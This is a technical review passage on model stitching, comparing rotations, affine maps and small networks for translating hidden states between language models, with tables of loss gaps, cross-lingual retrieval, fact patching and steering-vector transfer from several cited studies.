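The rotation fitted by activation matching misses 23% of the variance of the coordinate that matters, although another rotation reproduces that coordinate exactly. Comparing maps that were all fitted by activation matching can therefore make rotations look worse than they are. It can do the same to low-rank maps and narrow networks, whose outputs also share a limited number of parameters.

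Least squares and task-loss training agree on the best affine map when errors are small and the sensitivity $H$ is constant, but neither condition holds very well in practice. In Kotama and colleagues' experiment, affine maps left about half of the target's variance unexplained. $H$ also varies between tokens. After "the capital of France is", a slight change in the hidden state may move a lot of probability away from the right answer, while after "and" it may make little difference. Task-loss training can find a better affine map because it would allow a larger error in the second case to reduce the error in the first, whereas least squares weights both equally.

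### What task-loss training can find instead

Task-loss training does not directly reward a map for reproducing the target's hidden states. When the source and target are the same model, joined at the same layer, the identity map is a perfect translation and leaves a loss gap of exactly zero. Task-loss training can still lower the loss by adapting the model to the training text, which makes the gap negative. If the gap measured similarity, a negative value would mean that some altered version of a layer resembles it more closely than the layer itself does.

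An Apollo Research post on removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small gives an idea of how large this adaptation can be. For comparison, the post includes an ordinary fine-tuned copy of the model. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, from 3.095 to 2.989 nats. It changes every weight, so a single map in the middle of the network would probably lower the loss by less than this 0.11 nats. Even half of that would be a sizeable error when the whole gap being compared is around 0.3 nats.

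Tedeschini's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, stitched models from different families, whose vocabularies number their tokens differently. Because of a configuration error, some runs scored the target's output against the source's numbering. If number 500 is "river" in the source's vocabulary and "seven" in the target's, the stitched model had to give "seven" a high score when the correct next token was "river". The target's weights were frozen, so the connector had to produce hidden states that made the target output nonsense in its own vocabulary.

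The stitching partly succeeded. The stitched models had high losses, at 6.2 to 7.6 nats, but scored 34% to 49% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage and guessing gives 25%. Tedeschini then plotted the connector's outputs alongside the target model's own hidden states for the same tokens. The two sets formed separate clusters that came together only near the last layers, and the connector's outputs were packed much more tightly.

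These plots are two-dimensional projections, and the target's normal hidden states couldn't have satisfied the objective. The plots therefore show only that frozen layers can work with such unnatural states, not that task-loss training usually produces them. The risk of producing them is greater with nonlinear connectors. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, joined the lower layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, an image transformer, and got close to the accuracy of the original models. The two designs may have more in common than one would expect, but a connector powerful enough to join them could also be doing a good part of the computation.

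Activation matching is safer for measuring similarity because it penalizes any difference from the target's own states. Task-loss training is better for finding the lowest loss a given kind of map can reach. A map with a lower loss but a much higher squared error than the least-squares map probably produces a different kind of input that the later layers happen to handle well.

### Affine joins within three model families

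The two models in each of Chen and colleagues' pairs share a tokenizer and have broadly the same training data, so the conditions are favourable for stitching.

For each pair of models, a fixed layer of the smaller model was matched to the layer of the larger one that scored highest on singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA keeps only the highest-variance directions of each set of hidden states, then averages the canonical correlations between them. It takes little compute and finds the layer with the closest linear relation to the fixed one, but that layer may not give the lowest loss after stitching. Choosing layers this way also gives affine maps a slight advantage over nonlinear ones, which might do better at another layer.

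The 180,000 training texts came from OpenWebText, cut to 512 tokens each for Pythia and GPT-2 and to 128 for Gemma. One pass is at most 92 million tokens, or 23 million for Gemma, far more than is needed to fit an affine map of this size. Chen and colleagues then measured the next-token loss on the following 1,000 texts. The table below gives their losses in nats, and its last two columns are differences calculated from those figures.

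| Source → target | Layers used | Source alone | Target alone | Stitched | Loss gap | Stitched minus source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m → 160m | 3 of 6, then 8 of 12 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 6 of 12, then 14 of 24 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2b → 9b | 20 of 26, then 9 of 42 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160m → 70m | 4 of 12, then 3 of 6 | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
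| GPT-2 medium → small | 10 of 24, then 6 of 12 | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9b → 2b | 33 of 42, then 6 of 26 | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

These figures come from the preprint, whose abstract calls the representation spaces of small and large models "similar". The abstract of the conference version, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, calls them "highly similar". The GPT-2 results fit the stronger wording fairly well. However, the stitched Gemma model's loss is 0.92 nats higher than its target's, which makes its perplexity 2.5 times as high. That is hard to describe as close to the original performance.

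All six stitched models still predict text far better than chance. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so even the worst join passes on a lot of usable information. We can't tell from the table how much of each gap comes from restricting the maps to affine ones.

### The smaller model as a bottleneck

Chen and colleagues conclude that the worse model of each pair, generally the smaller one, consistently limits the stitched model. If this were the only limit, the stitched loss should be close to the smaller model's own loss in every row.

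That is true of only one row, the join from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. The stitched Pythia model is 0.39 nats worse than Pythia-70m alone, and the stitched Gemma model is 0.76 nats worse than Gemma-2-2b alone. When the join runs from large to small, all three stitched models are worse than both parents. A weak parent can explain why a stitched model does worse than the strong parent, but not why it does worse than the weak one, so the rest of the loss must come from the join.

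Tedeschini's results suggest the same thing, because the source was the stronger model in that thesis. The source models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had losses of 2.19 and 2.20 nats on the thesis's test text, and the target models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2b, had losses of 2.23 and 2.42 nats. The best stitched models still had losses of 3.14 to 3.23 nats.

The evidence that the source sets the limit is better at the end of the network. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps between the last hidden states of separately trained models, so that only the target's output head, the matrix that scores the vocabulary, remained after the join. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B alone scored 58% and Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 70%. Qwen's hidden states scored 68% through Llama's head, while Llama's hidden states scored 48% through Qwen's head. With 100 questions, the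 uncertainty on each score is about 5 points, but Gorbett and Jana found the same pattern in four other pairs. An output head does little computing, so it can't improve or degrade the source's results much. Joins in the middle of the network are different because many of the target's layers still have to process the mapped states.

It isn't clear why the Gemma join from small to large does so badly. One possible cause is that it comes late in both models, with only nine layers of the larger one remaining. Another is that Chen and colleagues left out special tokens when fitting their maps. Gemma's input normally begins with a start marker, and transformers often direct much of their attention to such a marker, whose hidden state is usually very unlike the others. If the evaluation passed this state through a map that had never been fitted on it, all later tokens would have attended to a faulty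 vector. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their weak steering results on chat-formatted prompts, where the map had not been fitted on the markers between turns. If this is the cause, adding the start marker to the fitting data would reduce the gap without changing the kind of map.

Part of the loss may also depend on what kind of information the source contains. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering animals. They ran all versions through the smaller model and classed sparse-autoencoder features as structural if they were active in every version, and as semantic otherwise. For GPT-2, they compared each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction before and after the transfer to the larger model. Structural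 features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. A map can't recover these distinctions if the smaller model doesn't represent them. However, the measure is only a correlation, and the rewriting was noisy.

### Why a round trip can be nearly lossless

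Chen and colleagues also mapped one model's hidden states to the other model's space and back, then let the original model finish the prediction. When the original model was the smaller one, this round trip raised next-token loss by 0.02 nats for Pythia, less than 0.01 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Gemma. Tedeschini takes the result to mean that translation between the models is practically lossless.

The round trip doesn't test this, because no layer of the other model ever processes the mapped state. Take any $d_A \times d_B$ matrix $R$ with $d_B \ge d_A$ and independent rows, for example one filled with random numbers. Multiplying a hidden state by $R$ and then by

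$$R^{+} = R^\top (RR^\top)^{-1}$$

returns it unchanged, since $RR^{+} = I$. The round trip is then perfectly lossless even if the second model is untrained, or doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues' training objective also rewards invertibility directly, through its inversion penalty. A near-zero cost therefore shows that the maps invert each other, and not that the second model can use what it receives.

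For the Gemma pair, mapping the smaller model's states into the larger model's space and back adds 0.01 nats of loss, while letting the larger model finish the prediction gives a gap of 0.92 nats. The mapping preserves almost all the information, but the larger model's later layers can't use it well in that form.

Round trips from the larger model, which pass through a narrower space, added 0.15 nats of next-token loss for Pythia, 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for Gemma. The GPT-2 figure means that a 768-dimensional summary of the larger model's 1,024-dimensional hidden state keeps nearly everything its later layers need. Compressing the larger model's states without using the smaller model would probably give an equally good summary.

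The transferred sparse autoencoders are a more demanding test, because the smaller model's autoencoder must reconstruct the state halfway through the round trip. Chen and colleagues measured how much the loss rises when the autoencoder's output replaces the hidden state.

| Pair | Round trip from the larger model | Autoencoder in the smaller model | Transferred autoencoder in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
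| Pythia | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For GPT-2, the separate loss increases from the round trip and the autoencoder sum to 0.12 nats, but using both together raises the loss by 0.96 nats. The autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the smaller model's own hidden states, and it evidently reconstructs the mapped ones much less well. This suggests that the mapped states differ from native ones in ways that the return map can undo but the autoencoder can't. For the Gemma pair, the combined increase is roughly the sum of the separate ones, perhaps because the autoencoder is already inaccurate on native states.

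### How much a nonlinear map could still recover

If the stitched model can't beat its target, no better map could recover more than the loss gap. The limit is tighter if the stitched model can't beat its source either. In that case, a better map from the small model to the large one could recover at most 0.39 nats for Pythia (46% of the loss gap), 0.01 for GPT-2 (3%) and 0.76 for Gemma (83%). The GPT-2 pair would then be nearly useless for comparing kinds of map, because the affine map already does about as well as any map could, while the other two pairs would leave plenty of room for improvement.

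A stitched model's loss could fall below the source's, however, because another model's layers might make better use of the hidden states at the join than the source's own later layers do. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, while the model that joins it to GPT-2 medium has 20, 14 of which are wider. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 small's loss by 0.11 nats in Apollo Research's measurements, so even a model of that size can do better on this text. The hidden states of early layers usually still contain the identity of each token, and unlimited computation after the join could in principle reconstruct everything from that. The practical limit depends on how much computation the connector and the remaining layers can perform, and no simple formula gives it.

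These limits cover every possible improvement to the map, including a better affine map. Chen and colleagues' maps minimize squared error together with the inversion penalty, so an affine map trained on the task loss would probably close part of the gap. Only the rest of the improvement would come from nonlinearity.

Explained variance gives a rough idea of how large this gain might be. In Kotama and colleagues' experiment, replacing the affine map with a network reduced the unexplained variance by 14% in one direction and 9% in the other. If the loss gap shrank in proportion, as the formula for small errors implies, a nonlinear map would recover 0.03 to 0.04 nats for GPT-2, 0.07 to 0.12 for Pythia and 0.08 to 0.13 for Gemma. These figures are only a guess at the order of magnitude, because they apply a result for one pair of models to three others and the errors are too large for the formula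 to be reliable. Still, they suggest that nonlinear maps would leave most of the gap.

### The closest existing comparisons

Tedeschini comes closest to comparing an affine map with a nonlinear one by next-token loss. The thesis compares two connectors at the same layers of the same models, both trained on the task loss with the models frozen. In the first, the source's hidden state passes through the frozen encoder of a sparse autoencoder, a trainable affine layer, and the frozen decoder of the target's sparse autoencoder. In the second, the encoder and decoder are also trainable.

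The models in each pair have different tokenizers, so Tedeschini trained on passages of 32 tokens that both tokenizers split identically. This meant discarding 30% to 40% of the passages. The losses on such text, in nats, were:

| Source → target | Target alone | Frozen autoencoders | Everything trainable | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-3B | 2.23 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 3% |
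| Llama-3-8B → Gemma-2-2b | 2.42 | 3.27 | 3.14 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma-2-2b | 2.42 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 4% |

If the unmodified models were given longer passages than the stitched models, the loss gaps between them are somewhat too large, but this wouldn't affect the difference between the connectors.

The connector with frozen autoencoders is also nonlinear, so the small improvement doesn't show that a simple affine layer is enough. Tedeschini concludes that it does, in line with the thesis's hypothesis that features are linearly related. The connector's encoder ends in a ReLU and has eight times as many outputs as the hidden state has coordinates, or 32,768 for Llama-3-8B. The affine layer and the decoder after it are both linear, so they combine into a single matrix from these 32,768 features to the target's hidden state. As long as the decoder's rows span the target space, training the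 affine layer can produce any such matrix. The connector is therefore a very wide one-hidden-layer network with a fixed first layer. The comparison measures the benefit of training the first layer as well, which is 0.03 to 0.13 nats, and gives little information about the benefit of a nonlinearity.

A lower loss didn't reliably mean better answers, either. Making everything trainable slightly lowered the loss of both the Llama-to-Gemma and Llama-to-Qwen models, but it had opposite effects on their accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The Llama-to-Gemma model's accuracy rose from 28% to 56%, higher than Gemma's own 52%, while the Llama-to-Qwen model's fell from 42% to 35%.

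The connectors also depended heavily on matching tokens. When Tedeschini took the connectors trained on matched passages and tested them on ordinary text, their losses rose to between 10.4 and 11.4 nats, not much better than a uniform guess. Connectors trained on ordinary text did better there, but inconsistently. Making everything trainable lowered the loss from 6.72 to 4.49 nats for the Llama-to-Qwen pair but raised it from 7.11 to 7.26 for the Llama-to-Gemma pair. Given these uneven results, differences between the connectors may come from training difficulties as much as from what each can represent.

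Other work either omits a kind of map or doesn't compare the maps by next-token loss. Kotama and colleagues compared an affine map with a network on Wikipedia text, but not on equal terms, and they didn't test a rotation. Gorbett and Jana tested only affine maps, on 34 pairs of generative models, and judged the results by accuracy and the quality of the generated text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compares all three kinds, but by how well they match sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) measured how much stitching raised language models' loss, but to compare two activation functions (the nonlinear steps inside the feedforward layers) rather than kinds of map. Feeding the hidden states of a GeLU model into a SoLU model raised the loss less than the reverse.

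Gorbett and Jana found that affine maps failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and worked only at the last one or two, which they interpret as a similarity between the models' outputs and not between their reasoning. But Chen and colleagues' joins in the middle of GPT-2 worked well, and Tedeschini's at around three quarters of the depth worked moderately well. Gorbett and Jana used models with different tokenizers and fitted each map on 4,000 examples, pairing tokens by where they end in the text. Where the tokenizers disagree, the paired hidden states are computed from slightly different stretches of text. The failure at earlier layers may therefore be partly due to imperfect pairing or limited data, in which case a nonlinear map wouldn't necessarily fix it.

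### A direct comparison

An experiment to fill this gap would need fairly little compute, since small models are enough. The best pair would be two models of the same size, with the same tokenizer and training data but different random seeds. Neither model would be much weaker than the other, so the source model's limitations couldn't obscure the differences between maps, as they may with GPT-2 small and medium. Later experiments could use pairs of models trained on different data.

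At one join, with the same training tokens for every map, the experiment would fit:

- a rotation with a shift, with and without a uniform scale;
- a whitened rotation;
- an affine map with a small ridge penalty;
- the same affine map plus a ReLU correction, starting from zero, at a range of hidden widths.

At a width of 768, a correction with 64 hidden units adds about 98,000 parameters and one with 12,288 adds about 19 million. If the loss fell quickly and then levelled off as the correction grew across this range, that would suggest a simple curved relation between the two spaces, whereas a steady fall would be more typical of a connector that is taking over part of the computation.

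Each map would need to be trained both by activation matching and on the task loss, because activation matching puts rotations at a disadvantage and task-loss training allows unnatural hidden states. A rotation has to stay exactly a rotation during task-loss training, which can be ensured by writing it as the exponential of an antisymmetric matrix, for example. All losses should be measured on the same held-out tokens, so that the unpredictability of the text cancels out when maps are compared. A gain of 0.01 nats could then be measurable. A second test on a different kind of text would reveal overfitting.

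Several joins should act as controls. Joining the target to itself at the same layer, with task-loss training, measures how much each map lowers the loss by adapting to the text. Replacing the source with an untrained network, as Bansal and colleagues did, measures how much each map can lower the loss when there is no learned computation to translate. An untrained network still passes on the identity of the tokens, so a wide connector could lower the loss somewhat. If going from 768 to 12,288 hidden units lowered the loss by 0.05 nats with the trained source and by a similar amount with the untrained one, the extra units would probably be adding their own computation. The comparison isn't exact, because an untrained source leaves a much larger gap to close. Running the experiment at several depths would help, since a connector that only translates should have no particular advantage at joins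 where the source still has computation left to do.

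## Retrieval, patching and steering through each kind of map

Several studies compare rotations with more flexible maps on tasks other than next-token prediction. Some check whether a mapped hidden state is closest to its true counterpart in the target model. Others insert mapped vectors into the target model and observe how its predictions change. The ranking of the maps depends on the task and sometimes differs between two scores from the same experiment.

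### Matching sentences between single-language models

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues fitted a rotation, an affine map and a small network to the same data. They used the Goldfish models, a family of small language models each trained on text in a single language. The versions they tested have 12 layers, a width of 768 and 125 million parameters, and no two share a vocabulary. The researchers fitted maps in both directions between all 36 pairs of models from nine languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi.

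Two models for different languages have no matching tokens, so Zhou and colleagues paired sentences with their translations. For each sentence they averaged the hidden states of all its tokens, giving more weight to later tokens, whose states reflect more of the sentence. They had about 5,000 sentences per pair of languages and set aside a fifth for testing. They fitted all three maps by minimizing squared error, with a ridge penalty on the affine map. The nonlinear map was a network with one hidden layer of 768 ReLU units.

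The retrieval test maps each test sentence into the target model's space and picks the target sentence at the smallest angle to it. Accuracy is the share of test sentences for which the pick is the correct translation. A harder version adds the sentences used for fitting to the candidates. The table gives averages over all 36 pairs at the last layer.

| Map | Squared error | Retrieval, test sentences only | Retrieval, all sentences |
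|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.258 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Rotation | 0.689 | 88.7% | 77.5% |
| Affine | 0.439 | 81.4% | 66.3% |
| Network | 0.456 | 80.9% | 64.3% |

For every pair of languages, the affine map had lower squared error than the rotation but also lower retrieval accuracy, so a few unusual languages can't be responsible for the reversal in ranking.

### Why a lower error can come with worse retrieval

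Squared error depends on both the length and the direction of the mapped vector. If $\hat y$ is the mapped vector, $y$ its true counterpart and $\theta$ the angle between them, then

$$\|\hat y - y\|^2 = \|\hat y\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,\|\hat y\|\,\|y\|\cos\theta.$$

For a given angle $\theta$ between $\hat y$ and $y$, the error is smallest when $\hat y$ has length $\|y\|\cos\theta$. If the cosine is 0.7, a mapped vector as long as $y$ has an error of $0.60\|y\|^2$, and shortening it to $0.7\|y\|$ reduces the error to $0.51\|y\|^2$. Shortening the vector doesn't change the angle, so retrieval by angle gives the same answer.

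An affine map can shorten its output like this, but a plain rotation can't. The error without any map, 2.258, allows a rough estimate of this effect. If the two models' vectors are equally long on average and point in unrelated directions, each model contributes half of that error, or 1.13. The rotation's error of 0.689 then corresponds to an overall cosine of about 0.69, and adding the best uniform scale would lower the error to about 0.58. On these assumptions, about two fifths of the affine map's advantage in squared error comes from shorter vectors and has no effect on retrieval. Some of the rest may come from the constant shift, which Zhou and colleagues include only in the affine map.

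Shorter vectors explain why the lower error doesn't help retrieval. They don't explain why retrieval gets worse, but uneven shrinkage could. In the earlier example of two noisy models with identical spaces, least squares multiplied the first coordinate by 0.8 and the second by 0.2. If a source sentence and its translation are both at $(2, 1)$, 27° from the first axis, least squares maps the source sentence to $(1.6, 0.2)$, only 7° from that axis. An unrelated target sentence at $(2, 0.3)$, which is 9° from the axis, then becomes the nearest candidate. The rotation leaves the source sentence at $(2, 1)$, so its translation is still the nearest. Noise will sometimes push a rotated vector towards a wrong neighbour too, but it doesn't push all of them towards the same axis.

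Zhou and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a rotation preserves every angle among the source vectors while the other maps distort them. This is incomplete because retrieval compares mapped source vectors with target vectors, so preserving the source's angles helps only if the target has similar ones. If the target were exactly a stretched copy of the source, the affine map would retrieve every sentence and the rotation would make mistakes.

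A shortage of data may also have contributed. Sampling error from fitting on about 4,000 sentences should add roughly 19% of the unpredictable variance to the affine map's squared error and 10% to the rotation's, by the rule of thumb in the section on neural networks. The ridge penalty reduces the affine map's figure by an unknown amount. Including the fitting sentences among the candidates lowered accuracy by 11 points for the rotation, 15 for the affine map and 17 for the network. Extra candidates make the task harder for any map, but a map that has partly memorized its fitting data might also place new sentences too close to the fitting sentences.

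The affine map may still contain the information that retrieval needs. A ridge solution is generally invertible when there are more sentences than coordinates, so one could undo much of the shrinkage afterwards, for example by whitening both sets of vectors before comparing them. Plain cosine similarity gives the shrunken directions very little weight. The reversal therefore depends on both the map and the scoring rule, and a different rule might reduce it.

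### The claim that a rotation is nearly sufficient

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a rotation is nearly sufficient to align the models, which is reasonable for finding translations. Accuracy is even higher in the middle layers. At layer 8, with the larger set of candidates, it reaches 98.1% from English to French, 97.7% to Chinese and 92.2% to Arabic.

The rotation reproduces the target's hidden states poorly. At the same layer, the norm of its error matrix is 0.79 to 0.93 times the norm of the matrix of target vectors. The squared error is therefore 62% to 86% of the target's squared norm, so the rotation accounts for only 14% to 38%. Retrieval can still succeed because the true translation only has to be closer to the rotated vector than the other candidates are, even if it is still far away.

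They argue that the leftover error is large but harmless. They cite its effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors occupies. The target's vectors effectively occupy 43 to 67 of the 768 directions, while the errors occupy 147 to 246. Most of the error also lies outside the target's main directions, with 88% to 93% outside the top ten and 68% to 73% outside the top 50. They infer that the error has no concentrated structure for an affine map or a network to fit, and that this is why neither improved retrieval.

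That inference is hard to reconcile with the affine map's squared error, which was 36% lower than the rotation's on new sentences. The affine map therefore fit something that the rotation didn't. (The 36% is for the last layer and the ranks are for layer 8, but the pattern of errors was the same at every layer.) An affine map predicts each target coordinate separately, so it can reduce errors spread over hundreds of directions as well as errors concentrated in a few. Shrinking the directions that the two models hardly share would have this effect.

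Most of the error is in directions where the target's states vary little, but it could still be harmful because the target's later layers may depend on those directions. Measuring next-token loss would help to settle this, but these results don't include it. Zhou and colleagues mention preliminary work in which they stitched two Goldfish models into a bilingual one that approached a jointly trained model, but they give no figures.

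The network's result is weak evidence about whether the relation between the models is nonlinear. A ReLU network with 768 hidden units can reproduce any affine map, yet this one had a higher squared error than the affine map on all 36 pairs. It may have overfitted, since it has about 1.2 million parameters and was trained on about 4,000 sentences, or training may not have found a good solution.

Averaging over a sentence mixes the states of many words, so it could also hide relations that a nonlinear map would capture. Zhou and colleagues measured the models' similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products among one model's vectors with those among the other's and equals 1 if the two sets of inner products are proportional. At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.76 for sentences but only 0.36 for individual words. Stitching needs a map for individual tokens, which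 may be much harder to fit than a map for sentence averages.

### Patching a fact from one model into another

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a target model can use the rotated states. They used activation patching, which means replacing a hidden state during a run and observing how the prediction changes. In a typical trial, the English model reads "The capital of France is", and the German model reads the German version of the same sentence about Japan. At the last token of the word for Japan, they overwrite the German model's hidden state with the rotated English state for France. They do this at every layer from some starting layer to the top, with a separate rotation for each. The German model predicts the next token at the end of the prompt, so attention has to carry the new information there from the country's name.

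A trial succeeds if the patch raises the probability of the donor's answer, such as Paris. The 30 countries give 870 combinations of donor and original. Patching the target model with its own states for the donor country succeeded in 76% to 98% of trials, depending on the language. This range is a practical ceiling. Patching with rotated English states succeeded in 66% to 85% of trials across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Patching with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as the English states succeeded in about half of trials, and patching with unrotated English states succeeded in fewer than half.

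This is impressive in that the researchers had fitted the rotations on averages over whole sentences and applied them unchanged to single tokens in an unrelated task. But the abstract overstates the result when it says that the patch "flips the prediction" to the English model's answer. The measure only requires Paris to become more likely, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would count. The researchers also picked the starting layer separately for each language, partly to maximize the rotation's success. With a fixed start at layer 2, the figure for German falls from 85% to 80%.

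They used that fixed start for six further kinds of fact, again from English to German:

| Relation | Trials | German model's own states | Rotated English states | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City → country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country → continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark → city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
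| Work → author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work → composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Invention → inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

Random vectors succeed in 5% to 64% of trials, depending on the relation, so 50% isn't a general chance level, and the rotation's score is meaningful only when compared with the random vectors' score for the same relation. By that comparison, the rotation carries some information about all seven relations, though for works and their composers the difference is within the margin of error. In the last two rows, the rotation beats the German model's own states, which suggests that a ceiling based on 56 trials isn't very reliable.

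The researchers also tried the affine map but left it out of their main results. It raised the probability of the donor's capital, but it also raised that of the original capital, often by more. They therefore used a stricter measure, the rise in the log probability of the donor's capital (Paris) minus the rise for the original (Tokyo), which was negative for the affine map. This is a good reason not to treat the map's successes as evidence that it transferred facts.

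They don't report the stricter measure for the rotation. The main measure would count a patch that made both capitals more likely as a success, so we can't tell how often the rotation did this. The random vectors rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the right size usually makes the donor's capital more likely. But a rotated state might carry only the information that some other country is under discussion, which could raise the probability of many capitals at once. Applying the stricter measure to the rotation would show whether it does better than the affine map. It would also help to patch in a third country, such as Brazil, and check whether Paris still becomes more likely.

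The affine map may have failed because the researchers fitted it on sentence averages. They found that it made the patched states too large. Sentence averages vary less than the states of single tokens, so the state for a country's name probably lies outside the range of the fitting data, where an affine map can amplify unusual directions. The map's constant shift is also correct only for sentence averages. A rotation is safer on unfamiliar inputs because it can't change a vector's length, but an affine map fitted on individual tokens might have done much better.

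### Steering with mapped word vectors

Murphy and Brostow tested whether steering vectors, which push a model's output in a chosen direction when added to its hidden states, still work after a rotation or a ridge map carries them into another model. They computed one vector for every word. If $u_t$ is the unembedding's vector for word $t$, and $J_\ell$ is the derivative of the final hidden state with respect to the state at layer $\ell$, averaged over many texts, then

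$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

(with vectors as columns) is the direction at layer $\ell$ that raises the word's score most.

They used 6,000 words to fit both maps between two models' word vectors, rather than between their hidden states. They then mapped the vectors of 300 other words and added each mapped vector to the receiving model's hidden states. The test covered 56 directed pairs among 17 models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

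One score was how often the chosen word became the receiving model's top choice among 2,500 candidates. The other covered the remaining 2,499 words, because steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" much more than that of "carburetor". For these words, Murphy and Brostow computed the rank correlation between the probability changes caused by the mapped vector and those caused by the receiving model's own vector.

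| Score | Rotation | Ridge | Model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, middle layers | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Side effects, late layers | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Chosen word comes top, middle layers | 95.5% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

The ridge map reproduced side effects better than the rotation did but was worse at producing the chosen word. In late layers, the rotation matched or beat ridge at producing the word for 49 of the 56 pairs, although both maps raised the word's log probability by an average of 17.6 nats.

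Most of the ridge map's lead on side effects seems to come from real differences in how far the two models' word vectors spread in each direction. A whitened rotation, which stretches directions without ridge's shrinkage, scored 0.84 in middle layers and 0.77 in late ones, closing 83% to 86% of the gap to ridge. Shorter vectors can't explain the lead, because every steering vector was rescaled to a standard length before use.

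Shrinkage in the ridge map may explain why the rotation is better at producing the chosen word. Side effects across thousands of words probably depend mostly on broad directions, such as the one that separates animals from machines. Ranking "dog" above "puppy" depends on finer distinctions, which are harder to predict from another model, and ridge shrinks these most. This is a guess, but it would account for both rankings. More data might also improve the ridge map, since 6,000 words and a width of several thousand gave it only a word or two per unknown.

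Murphy and Brostow repeated the side-effect test with the average hidden state at the end of texts that finish with a given word, which is closer to the vectors used in stitching. The rotation scored 0.81 and ridge 0.89. In a separate test, they used a rotation fitted on such averages to map vectors for seven character traits between four chat models. The mapped vectors moved every testable trait in the right direction, with 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors on average. The trait vectors came from whole replies, so the rotation again worked on vectors unlike those it was fitted on.

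Which map steers better can also depend on the steering strength. In one experiment, researchers steered Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, towards seeing a different object. At the same moderate strength, ridge succeeded in 85% of tests and the rotation in 72%. The researchers then chose the best strength for each map on separate examples. The rotation's best strength was higher, and at that strength it succeeded in 87% of tests, compared with 84% for ridge.

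### Affine transfer from small models to large ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that, at suitably chosen layers, an affine map approximately relates the hidden states of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. To test this, they fitted affine maps from smaller models to larger ones and used them to transfer steering vectors. In one example, they mapped a vector for dogs from Gemma-2B and added it to the hidden states of Gemma-9B. This changed Gemma-9B's continuation of a sentence from a remark about a new religion to text about a dog-catcher and fleas. They report strong evidence that affine maps can preserve the effects of steering.

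Their theoretical argument starts from a universal space of features with more dimensions than either model has. For a given text, let $z$ be the vector in that space. Written with row vectors, the two models' hidden states are

$$h_S = zP_S + b_S, \qquad h_T = zP_T + b_T,$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ project the universal space down to each model's width. Bello and colleagues then recover the target state from the source state with the matrix $P_S^{+}P_T$, where $P_S^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $P_S$.

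Because $P_S$ reduces the number of dimensions, $P_SP_S^{+}$ isn't the identity, and the pseudo-inverse restores only the part of $z$ that the source kept. The affine relation is therefore exact only if, for the texts in question, the target uses nothing that the source dropped, which is a strong assumption when the target is the larger model.

Their framework might even favour nonlinear maps, because it assumes that each text activates only a few of the many features. Nonlinear methods can often reconstruct such a sparse combination from fewer measurements than there are dimensions, which is the basis of compressed sensing in signal processing. A nonlinear map could therefore recover parts of $z$ that no affine map can, although successful affine steering is not evidence for or against this happening in practice.

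Transferring a single direction is much easier than transferring a whole hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker's affine maps transferred probes into Gemma well, even though the maps explained less than half of the variance on the texts in question. A probe reads only one direction, so errors in the others don't affect it. The later layers of a stitched model read the whole state, and stitching with Chen and colleagues' affine maps left loss gaps of up to 0.92 nats.

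### Passing hidden states between copies of one model

*StateBridge* has four copies of Qwen3-4B work on a problem in turn, as planner, critic, refiner and judge. It maps the last-layer hidden states of one copy's message to the input embeddings that the next copy expects. The hidden states have norms about 140 times those of the embeddings, so the method also has to rescale them. In an ablation, scores were lower with ridge regression than with a rotation. This seems to support rotations, but the ablation involves only one model.

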